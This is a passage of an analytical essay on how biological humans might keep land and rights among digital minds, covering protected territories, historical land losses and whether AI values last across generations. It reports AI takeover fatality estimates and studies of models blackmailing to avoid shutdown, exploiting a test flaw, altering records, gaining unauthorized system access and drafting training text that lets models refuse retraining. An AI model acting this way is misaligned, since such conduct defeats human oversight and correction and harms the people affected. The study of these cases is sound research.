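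Humans could make their guarantees fairer by basing them on need instead of species. A right to food and clean air could cover any being that eats and breathes. Every mind that thinks at human speed or slower, including retired emulations, could have a right to enough time to respond to new laws. Savings protections could cover everyone who owned property before a certain date. These rules would come closer to satisfying the non-discrimination principles and would give many digital minds a personal reason to defend the guarantees.

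Guarantees that also covered slow digital minds would be easier to abuse. Someone could create a trillion slow minds to claim benefits meant for humans, so the law would still have to limit copying. A guarantee that covered only humans would cost less and be simpler to enforce, but fewer digital minds would have anything to lose if the government broke it.

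## Protected territories for biological humans

Humans would need fewer legal guarantees if they lived where digital minds had no reason to go. Several writers expect the two groups to live mostly apart, either in different parts of Earth or with humans on Earth and digital minds in space.

### Cities, zones and a human Earth

In the scenario described in Hanson's *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* (2016), biological humans and ems (brain emulations) live apart without anyone planning it. Em cities would be too hot and dense for ordinary people, who would control most of the rest of the planet. Ems could easily buy that land, but would not bother as long as their cities had enough energy, raw materials and cooling. They would crowd together because signals take time to travel. Hanson calculates that two ems running 1,000 times faster than humans must be within about 15 kilometers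 of each other to meet in virtual reality without a noticeable delay.

This arrangement might not last long. If em cities covered a thousandth of the Earth's land and their area doubled every month along with the economy, they would cover it all in ten months. Taller buildings would slow this, but Hanson also expects the em era to end after a year or two.

In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark imagines three kinds of zone. Machine zones contain factories and computers but no biological life. Humans, robots and hybrids share the mixed zones, where land is so expensive that most human owners have sold a little to AIs for a permanent basic income. In the human-only zones, residents ban machines with human-level intelligence and live much as people do today, but with less poverty and disease. The human-only zones exist because groups of humans agreed early on never to sell land there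 to non-humans, and because the AIs respect private property.

Tegmark doubts this arrangement would be stable. The AIs would not need humans for anything, and the smartest one might take over the others. The AIs could also get the land legally, by persuading residents to campaign for land sales or by offering to save a sick child. Even if the AIs did nothing, low birth rates could empty the zones within a few thousand years.

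The roboticist Hans Moravec thought that industry would move away from people to save money. In *The Age of Robots* (1993), automated companies choose cheap sites that humans find too hot, dry, poisonous or remote, and humans live on the taxes these companies pay. Elon University describes a later stage of Moravec's scenario, in which robots build factories in the asteroid belt, where no rules limit pollution or noise. Humans control the robots through parent companies on Earth, so a problem arises if a company goes out of business and leaves its research division in space. According to *Superhumanism* (Platt, 1995), Moravec expected the Earth to remain a human reserve only until a robot civilization absorbed it, and he welcomed this.

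Leaving the whole Earth to humans would require digital minds to want to live elsewhere, and fast minds might not. A seven-month trip to Mars would feel like almost 600 years to a mind running 1,000 times as fast as a human's, which is why Hanson expects ems to have little interest in space travel. Simpler robots could go first and build computers, and the minds could then follow by radio.

### What it would cost to spare the Earth

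Suppose digital minds eventually surround the Sun with solar collectors, an arrangement known as a Dyson sphere. To keep the Earth habitable, they would have to leave a gap for its sunlight. The Earth blocks a disc of area πR², where R is its radius. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, d, sunlight has spread over a sphere of area 4πd². The Earth's share is therefore

πR²/(4πd²) = (R/2d)²

With R = 6,370 km and d = 149.6 million km, this is about 4.5 parts in 10 billion.

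People could survive on much less. A human body runs on about 100 watts of food energy, which comes to 800 billion watts for eight billion people. The middle row of the table assumes that crops convert 1% of the sunlight they receive into food, a higher share than in most fields.

| What humans would keep | Power in trillions of watts | Share of the Sun's output | Same share of a $170 billion fortune |
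|---|---|---|---|
| All the sunlight that reaches the Earth | 174,000 | 4.5 in 10 billion | $77 |
| Enough sunlight to grow food | 80 | 2 in 10 trillion | 4 cents |
| Only the energy in the food | 0.8 | 2 in 1,000 trillion | 0.04 cents |

Digital minds would also give up the Earth's metals. The Earth contains about half the mass of the four inner planets, a much larger share than it receives of the Sun's light. But Mercury alone could supply almost 8 kilograms for every square meter of a sphere at its own distance from the Sun, which is plenty for thin mirrors. A more ambitious civilization might want the Sun too. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun holds the vast majority of the mass within four light-years, all of which could in principle go into computers. Taking the Sun apart would leave the Earth without sunlight or a star to orbit.

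The main drawback for AIs of sparing humans may be lost time. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive would delay an industrial expansion by less than a year, and probably by less than a month. With that delay, AIs would lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach.

Delaying growth by a month to protect humans would matter more to an impatient mind. To a mind running 1,000 times faster than a human's, a month would last 83 subjective years. If it valued gains 1% less for each of those years, a month's delay would more than halve the value it placed on them. A delay could also leave it behind its competitors. If two equal rivals were doubling their industry every month and one paused for a month, its share of their combined industry would fall from a half to a third.

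### Whether a small cost is a reason to expect generosity

Yudkowsky accepts the sunlight figure but argues that it should not reassure anyone. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), he compares the Earth's share to $77 of the $170 billion owned by Bernard Arnault, the French luxury goods magnate. Arnault could easily send a stranger $77, but he would do so only if he wanted to, not just because he is rich. Humans could not count on buying the sunlight either, since that would be like selling Arnault a cookie for $77, which works only if he can't get one for less elsewhere.

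The argument assumes that some AI would want all the sunlight. Yudkowsky thinks one would, because companies earn more from AIs that keep trying to achieve more and will replace any that are content with little. He cites a 2024 test in which OpenAI's model o1 had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The program had failed to start, so the model exploited a flaw in the test system, started the program itself and made it print the text.

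Readers on LessWrong objected to the essay's comparison with Arnault. One estimated that he has given roughly $100 million to charity, more than a million times $77. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, since Arnault chooses causes for his own reasons and could not fund every $77 request. Another reader replied that humans would be asking to keep something they already had, not for a gift. This is a better objection, especially if humans legally owned the Earth, because a billionaire who never gives money to strangers may still be unwilling to rob them.

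Greenblatt answers that even a slight motive to keep humans alive is enough when doing so takes very few resources. He guesses there is about an 85% chance that AIs that had seized power would have such a motive, because they cared a little or because someone else, such as an alien civilization, might reward them for it. He still guesses that about half of all people would die if AIs took over, and that the chance of extinction is 25%, partly because AIs might kill people while gaining power. A reader of his notes guesses that the chance of AIs caring even a little is at most 10% to 15%.

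Even if AIs have a slight motive to keep people alive, they might not preserve human territory. Greenblatt notes that AIs could boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software for perhaps a trillionth of all resources. One of Yudkowsky's readers argues that an AI willing to pay $1 for a person's survival would not pay for a space habitat after dismantling the Earth. Humans have some hope of surviving because keeping them alive would take few resources, but they have much less hope of keeping the planet.

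### What a territory needs in order to last

A territory that supplied its own food and power for eight billion people would need about an eighth of the Earth's land, not counting pasture, forests or reservoirs. Crops now cover about 16 million square kilometers, and solar farms averaging 10 watts per square meter would need another 2 million to supply the 20 trillion watts that people use. Humans who bought their food or power from outside could manage with less land, but their suppliers could then starve them or cut off their power without entering the territory.

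Borders would not stop heat or pollution from machine zones, so limits on industry would have to apply outside the territory too. Small machines would also be hard to keep out. Hanson calculates that a typical em with a robot body would stand two millimeters tall. A territory that banned intelligent machines might not be able to find them, and the ban would deprive it of the most capable guards.

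Humans would therefore need outside protection. Moravec suggests writing the law into the software of robot companies, including "police" clauses that make the companies act together against outlaws, and perhaps extending these clauses to defend the Earth against threats from space. This would work only as long as the robots kept the clauses when they designed their successors.

Several independent protectors would be safer than one, but they might still act too late. In 1839, Britain, Prussia and three other powers guaranteed Belgium's neutrality, but Germany invaded in 1914. Britain went to war partly over the guarantee, and Belgium regained its independence after four years of occupation. Digital occupiers running 1,000 times faster than biological humans would experience those four years as 4,000.

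### Cherokee removal and the Dawes Act

In a 1791 treaty, the United States guaranteed the Cherokees their remaining land in the Southeast. By the late 1820s the Cherokees had a written constitution, a newspaper and many prosperous farms. Georgia wanted the land, especially after prospectors found gold there, and claimed that its own laws applied. The Supreme Court rejected that claim in 1832, but President Andrew Jackson did nothing to stop Georgia.

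In 1835 a small group of Cherokees, without authority from their government, signed a treaty giving up the land. Most of the nation opposed it, but the Senate ratified it by a single vote. In 1838 soldiers began forcing out about 16,000 people. By a common estimate, around 4,000 died in camps or on the way to what is now Oklahoma.

Assadi blames the removal of the Cherokee on racist ideology and a shortage of police to keep settlers off their land. Assadi also thinks removal was a mistake even in terms of American self-interest, because it taught other tribes not to trust American offers and made later wars more expensive. If so, that expense did not deter the people whose decisions mattered. Georgia's settlers got the land immediately, while people elsewhere fought the wars and paid for them.

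Congress later broke up Native American territory without removing the people. Under the Dawes Act of 1887, it divided land that tribes had held in common into individual plots, typically 160 acres for the head of a household and 40 for a child. It declared the rest "surplus" and sold it to outsiders. The government was to hold the plots in trust for 25 years. According to Project 1492, a 1906 law let the Secretary of the Interior end the trust early for anyone he judged competent, which gave the owner full title but made the land taxable. Many owners then sold their plots or lost them over unpaid taxes.

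Native American land shrank from 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934, according to FEMA's *Allotment and Attempted Assimilation Period (1871-1928)*. The National Library of Medicine's *1887* puts the loss slightly lower, at just over 86 million acres. Either way, Native Americans lost more than 60% of their land in 47 years, or about 2% a year.

According to a history excerpted on Perlego, an online library, many of the law's supporters were trying to protect Native Americans from losing more land, while others wanted to speed up the loss.

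A human-only zone could disappear in much the same way. Its residents would be safe from buyers only while nobody was allowed to sell, but a law letting each of them sell might look like a gain in freedom. If owners sold 2% of the remaining land each year, about half the zone would be gone after 34 years, and digital buyers might never sell it back.

The Cherokees lost much of their second territory too. The 1835 treaty promised that their new land would never become part of a state without their consent, and the Dawes Act at first exempted it from allotment. Congress extended allotment to them in 1898 and made Oklahoma a state in 1907. Courts ruled in 2020 and 2021 that Congress had never abolished the Creek and Cherokee reservations. The rulings changed who could prosecute crimes there but did not return the land.

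### North Sentinel Island

India's protection of North Sentinel Island is a more hopeful example. The island, in the Bay of Bengal, covers about 60 square kilometers. Perhaps 50 to 200 people live there by hunting, fishing and gathering, and they usually drive visitors away with arrows. Indian law bars outsiders from landing or coming within five nautical miles, and the navy and coast guard patrol the area. The government stopped making regular attempts at contact in the 1990s, partly because the islanders probably have little immunity to common diseases.

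The islanders could not defeat India, and they sell nothing to it. They keep their territory because India wants to leave them alone and gives up only about 0.002% of its land by doing so. This is some evidence that the powerful sometimes make small sacrifices for people who are useless to them.

The protection of North Sentinel Island is imperfect. In 2018 John Allen Chau, an American missionary, paid fishermen to take him there, and the islanders killed him. Police arrested people who had helped Chau but did not pursue the islanders. In 2025 another American landed on the island and left a can of cola and a coconut. Police arrested him after he returned.

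India has been less generous where land is more valuable. In 2022 it approved a port, an airport and a new town on Great Nicobar, an island near a major shipping route, partly on land it had reserved for Indigenous people. Land reserved for biological humans on Earth would be in a similar position until digital minds had better sites in space.

### Separation or integration

Humans living apart from digital minds would have fewer disputes with them over land, noise and heat, and would be harder for them to persuade or cheat. But digital minds that never met humans would have fewer personal reasons to protect them, and a human-only territory would create the kind of separation that Assadi thinks makes expropriation more likely.

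Separation could make conflicts rarer without making humans safer. As an invented example, suppose integrated societies have a 1% chance of a serious conflict each year, and humans lose everything in 2% of these conflicts. The yearly risk of total loss is then 0.02%. If separation makes conflicts five times rarer but total loss 20 times more likely when one occurs, the yearly risk rises to 0.08%. Over 80 years, that is a 6% chance of losing everything, compared with 1.6% under integration.

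Economic separation seems more dangerous than physical separation. In Tegmark's human-only zones, people trade little with the machines, so the machines would lose almost nothing if the zones disappeared. Hanson's humans live far from em cities but still share the ems' financial system. Hanson also expects slow em retirees to be allies of humans, since a war or revolution would threaten both groups. Humans could invite some of these retirees to live in their territory, provided the law stopped the retirees from making enough copies of themselves to outnumber the humans.

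A digital mind that buys land in a protected territory from a human has a reason to defend the seller's original title, because its own title depends on it. A complete ban on such sales would protect the territory from gradual loss, but it would also remove this incentive. Leasing is riskier than selling, since a tenant who helps to abolish the landlord's title no longer has to pay rent. Humans could therefore sell digital minds a small, fixed part of the territory, perhaps 1%, and put the rest in a trust so that no individual resident could sell it.

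## Building digital minds that choose to protect humans

Trusts, vetoes and protected territories fail if a digital majority wants to abolish them and can do so safely. Shulman and Bostrom therefore suggest shaping what the majority wants. People would create a supermajority of digital minds that live very good lives, want to uphold the protections for humans, and design their successors to want the same.

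### How the commitment would pass between generations

The first generation of digital minds would need to want humans to keep their rights, and want its successors to share both wishes. Minds with only the first wish might always treat humans well and still build successors that don't care about humans, perhaps because those successors work a little faster.

Exact copying would make part of this task easy, because a perfect copy has the same goals as the original. Bostrom and Shulman therefore think copied minds could enforce minority rights permanently, though they point out that copied minds could enforce tyranny just as well. But guardians that never changed would eventually face the same problem as humans, because they would have to supervise minds far more capable than themselves.

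The guardians would therefore need upgrades, and any upgrade could change their goals. As a safeguard, Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a saved earlier version of a mind could observe how the modified version behaves, then approve or veto the change. Small upgrades would be easier to judge than large ones, but there would be more of them, and so more chances to make a mistake.

### Flawed training, drift and competition

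Digital minds might lack a commitment to protecting humans from the start. Training could produce minds that behave well in every test but would rob humans once they could do so safely. If the whole majority descended from one such mind, all the guardians would fail together. Suppose developers instead trained ten separate lines of equal size, each with a 5% chance of a hidden flaw. The protections would lose their two-thirds majority only if at least four lines were flawed, which has about a 0.1% chance of happening if the flaws are independent. The flaws might not be independent, because developers tend to use similar methods and data.

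Drift would be harder to notice. Suppose each generation fails to pass the commitment to a fraction *f* of its successors, and their descendants never regain it. After *n* generations, the share of minds that still have it is

(1 − f)^n

If digital minds run 1,000 times faster than humans and produce a new generation every 30 years of experienced time, each generation lasts 11 calendar days. About 2,667 generations then pass in an 80-year human life.

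| Loss per generation | Committed share after 3 years | Committed share after 80 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | Practically zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 7% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 77% |

To keep a two-thirds majority for 80 years, the loss has to stay below 0.015% per generation, or about one successor in 6,600.

The outlook is much better if committed minds can win back those that lose their commitment. If 1% of committed minds lose it in each generation and the rest win back 10% of the uncommitted ones, the committed share settles at 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01), or 91%, where losses and gains balance. But the committed minds have to notice the losses while they still have the power to reverse them.

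Competition could also turn a small uncommitted minority into a majority. Bostrom and Shulman warn that without regulation, whatever reproduces fastest in the very short run would override the values of existing governments and voters. Suppose 1% of digital minds lack the commitment and double their numbers every month. If the rest grow 0.01% more slowly because they support humans, the uncommitted minds need about 5,500 years to catch up. If the rest grow 10% more slowly because they carefully test every successor, the uncommitted minds catch up in five and a half years. Checking successors' loyalty could therefore threaten the committed minds' majority far more than supporting humans would.

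They could avoid this by requiring everyone to do the same checks. Bostrom and Shulman think society will need to be able to monitor even privately owned computers. To protect privacy, an AI inspector could examine everything on a computer, report only whether a crime was taking place, and then discard its memories of the inspection. The rule would have to cover every place where uncommitted minds could multiply, including space.

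### Experiments on instilling values

Nobody has tested whether values last through many generations of digital minds, but AI developers have measured how well they can instill values in current models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Anthropic's Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model learns that it is about to be shut down and that the man in charge of the shutdown is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him.

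Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations. This reduced the average rate of misbehavior across three kinds of dilemma only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%.

Another set of examples worked just as well with much less text, although the AI in it faced no temptation. It gave thoughtful advice to users who described their own ethical dilemmas. The model trained on this advice also did better in a broader audit than models trained on examples resembling the test. Claude had revised each answer to fit its constitution, and without this step the rate of misbehavior was 19% instead of about 1%. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail the values and behavior that Anthropic wants Claude to have.

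In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefits of training on the constitution documents lasted through further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses. This is encouraging, but the further training was also meant to make the model harmless, whereas commitments to humans would have to last through training that rewarded something else, such as profit.

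The models also answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe. Kutasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had not fully adopted Claude's character.

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was less optimistic seven months later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is a general assessment rather than a new experiment, but it is compatible with the earlier results, in which training on examples close to the test improved the test score without improving behavior in separate audits.

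Events in 2026 support the more cautious view. Case studies on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog describe agents that altered records, hid a code change or mislabeled a transcript, even after the company had made substantial progress in reducing blackmail. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

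Some early evidence also shows how AIs might shape their successors. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 devised training to reduce ten problems, such as deception, in other models. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones the agents had trained. But nobody has a test for loyalty that lasts a thousand generations, while public tests exist for the problems the agents worked on.

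An anecdote in *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform* (Lundqvist, 2026) points the other way. Lundqvist asked Claude Opus 5.5 to write training documents that would make a model accept human correction even in extreme cases. Claude added, without being asked, that a model may decline to carry out a change it finds abhorrent. The model trained on these documents never consented to objectionable retraining. A single case proves little, but drift could begin this way if each generation of models made similar small changes.

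### How much these results say about later minds

Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on small and medium-sized Claude models. They also saw improvements in larger ones, but have no systematic evidence that the methods will keep helping as models become more capable. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), a researcher writing for colleagues at Anthropic considers most current models "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about future ones.

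One reason for worry is that current tests don't put AIs in situations where they could successfully go rogue, which *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) calls "dangerous inputs." These situations matter most, and a digital majority would be in them every day. A model that declines to blackmail a fictional manager in a test might still act differently if it could take over a country.

It may also become harder to tell what a model is thinking. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. The interpretability team is therefore working on ways to inspect models' internal activity directly, which would also help digital minds check the successors they design.

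Even honest tests would need to be very large. If 1,000 minds each designed a successor and all 1,000 successors had the commitment, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate was below the 0.015% needed in the drift example would take about 20,000 trials without a failure.

Current research gives some reason to think that developers can instill values that carry over to new situations, especially if they teach the reasons behind them. It provides very little evidence about whether those values would last for 80 years at digital speed.

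### Brain emulations and AIs built from scratch

Nobody would have to train a brain emulation to care about people. It would remember having a childhood and a human body, and might have living parents or children. But it would mostly care about particular people, and once they died, it might feel no more for other humans than most of us feel for strangers.

Those attachments would also take a lot of time to keep up. To an emulation running 1,000 times faster than a human, a ten-minute phone call with its mother would last about a week. It could slow down to talk to her, but its rivals would then get a week ahead. An employer choosing which emulation to copy a million times might pick one that never takes such calls. Most of the next generation would then lack ties to humans, even though no one had set out to weaken them.

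Editing could remove attachments more directly. Bostrom and Shulman expect that people will be able to reprogram digital minds' goals electronically, and that experiments on exact copies could reveal weaknesses that all the copies share. An employer might offer to cure an emulation's homesickness, and afterwards the emulation might not want it back. Giving a saved earlier version a veto over such edits could prevent this, but it wouldn't stop selection, which changes the population without modifying any individual mind. Attachment would probably need a second protection, such as a rule that employers must copy many different people.

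AIs built from scratch would not be blank slates either, at least if they learned from human writing. Anthropic finds that AI assistants behave in humanlike ways largely by default. Claude, for example, once told employees that it would deliver snacks in person, wearing a navy blue blazer. But human writing contains villains as well as heroes, and Anthropic admits that even the people shaping an assistant's character do not fully know what that character is. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes models' character traits as "highly fluid and liable to change unexpectedly". In one of the fictional dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude.

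A digital majority would probably be safer if it began with brain emulations than with AIs built from scratch, because people have much more experience of how human minds behave. AIs may have an advantage, since designers could try to make them committed to all humans instead of a few relatives. A mixture might be safest, because the two kinds of mind are less likely to share a flaw. But brain emulation is so far behind AI that the first generations of digital minds will probably all be AIs.

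### The ethics of designing minds that consent

Human privileges would be easier to justify if the digital majority supported them, unless that support meant nothing because people had built it in. Shulman and Bostrom approach the question of whether built-in support counts by asking how we would judge the same treatment of human children, in line with their principles against discriminating between digital and biological minds.

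Parents and schools teach children to respect their elders and the law. Many people would object much more to engineering sperm or eggs so that a child was born with that respect. Shulman and Bostrom cite the philosophers Jürgen Habermas and Michael Sandel, who both criticized this kind of control. Habermas argued that children can question and reject their upbringing, but cannot answer back to a designer who acted before they existed. Sandel worried that parents who design their children lose the ability to accept them as they come.

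Shulman and Bostrom give two reasons why shaping a digital mind's desires may be different from engineering a human child's. Parents can leave a child's natural default alone, but programmers have to choose some goal or training method and may as well choose one with good consequences. An engineered child might also grow up guilty or frustrated if the added desire conflicts with deeper ones. Designers might be able to give a digital mind a more unified character, or add respect for humans in a way that hardly affects the rest of the mind's life.

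Neither reply fully settles the matter. Parents have to choose some school for their child, but that does not entitle them to choose one that trains the child to serve them. Removing inner conflict also removes a warning sign, because a mind that could not resent its treatment would never complain, however badly it was treated.

Bostrom and Shulman accept much of this in their later paper. They say that informed consent is not enough to protect AIs when somebody has engineered the consent, or when one unusually compliant mind can copy itself into a huge exploited underclass. They add that a mind's approval of its own existence does not justify creating it if its life will probably be miserable. By this standard, the terms matter as much as the minds' agreement to them. Asking minds that live well to leave humans 0.01% of all resources demands much less of them than lifelong servitude would.

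The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue that AIs with humanlike moral status should have self-respect and the freedom to explore values other than their makers'. That freedom would make a commitment to protecting humans more the minds' own, but also less secure. If one mind in 1,000 rejected it in each generation and none returned, only 7% would still hold it after 80 years. Forcibly retraining those minds would protect humans but defeat the purpose of the freedom. Persuading them would be fairer, and the earlier calculation suggests that persuasion could work even if it won back only a tenth of them.

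### Whether shared law can replace shared values

Hanson compares future humans to retirees and thinks that whether their neighbors obey a shared law matters more than what else those neighbors value. People with very different religions and tastes can already trade peacefully under the same courts.

This is a good argument against trying to make digital minds agree with us about everything. Laws also have a practical advantage, because it is much easier to see whether someone has stolen a house than to find out what they value.

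The usual objection is that law lasts only as long as powerful minds value it. Assadi and Weingast answer that powerful minds might defend the law to protect their own property. This would not help humans if digital minds could reliably separate human property from their own.

Valuing law in general might not be enough either. Law-abiding digital minds could still pass a law confiscating human property. Hanson acknowledges a similar exception, saying that people in a democracy might reasonably worry that large numbers of immigrants would vote to overturn the laws they prosper under. With a digital majority, that exception would become the normal situation. Humans would need the majority to value particular laws, including some that benefit humans but disadvantage the majority.

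Shared law could, however, greatly reduce how many minds need to have such values. Suppose a government can seize human property unless 30% of digital minds resist, and those who resist alone suffer for it. If 20% would resist because they care about humans, another 10% acting out of self-interest could stop the seizure, and they would know they weren't resisting alone. A committed minority might then do what Shulman and Bostrom ask of a supermajority, as long as enough other minds still had reason to fear the seizure.
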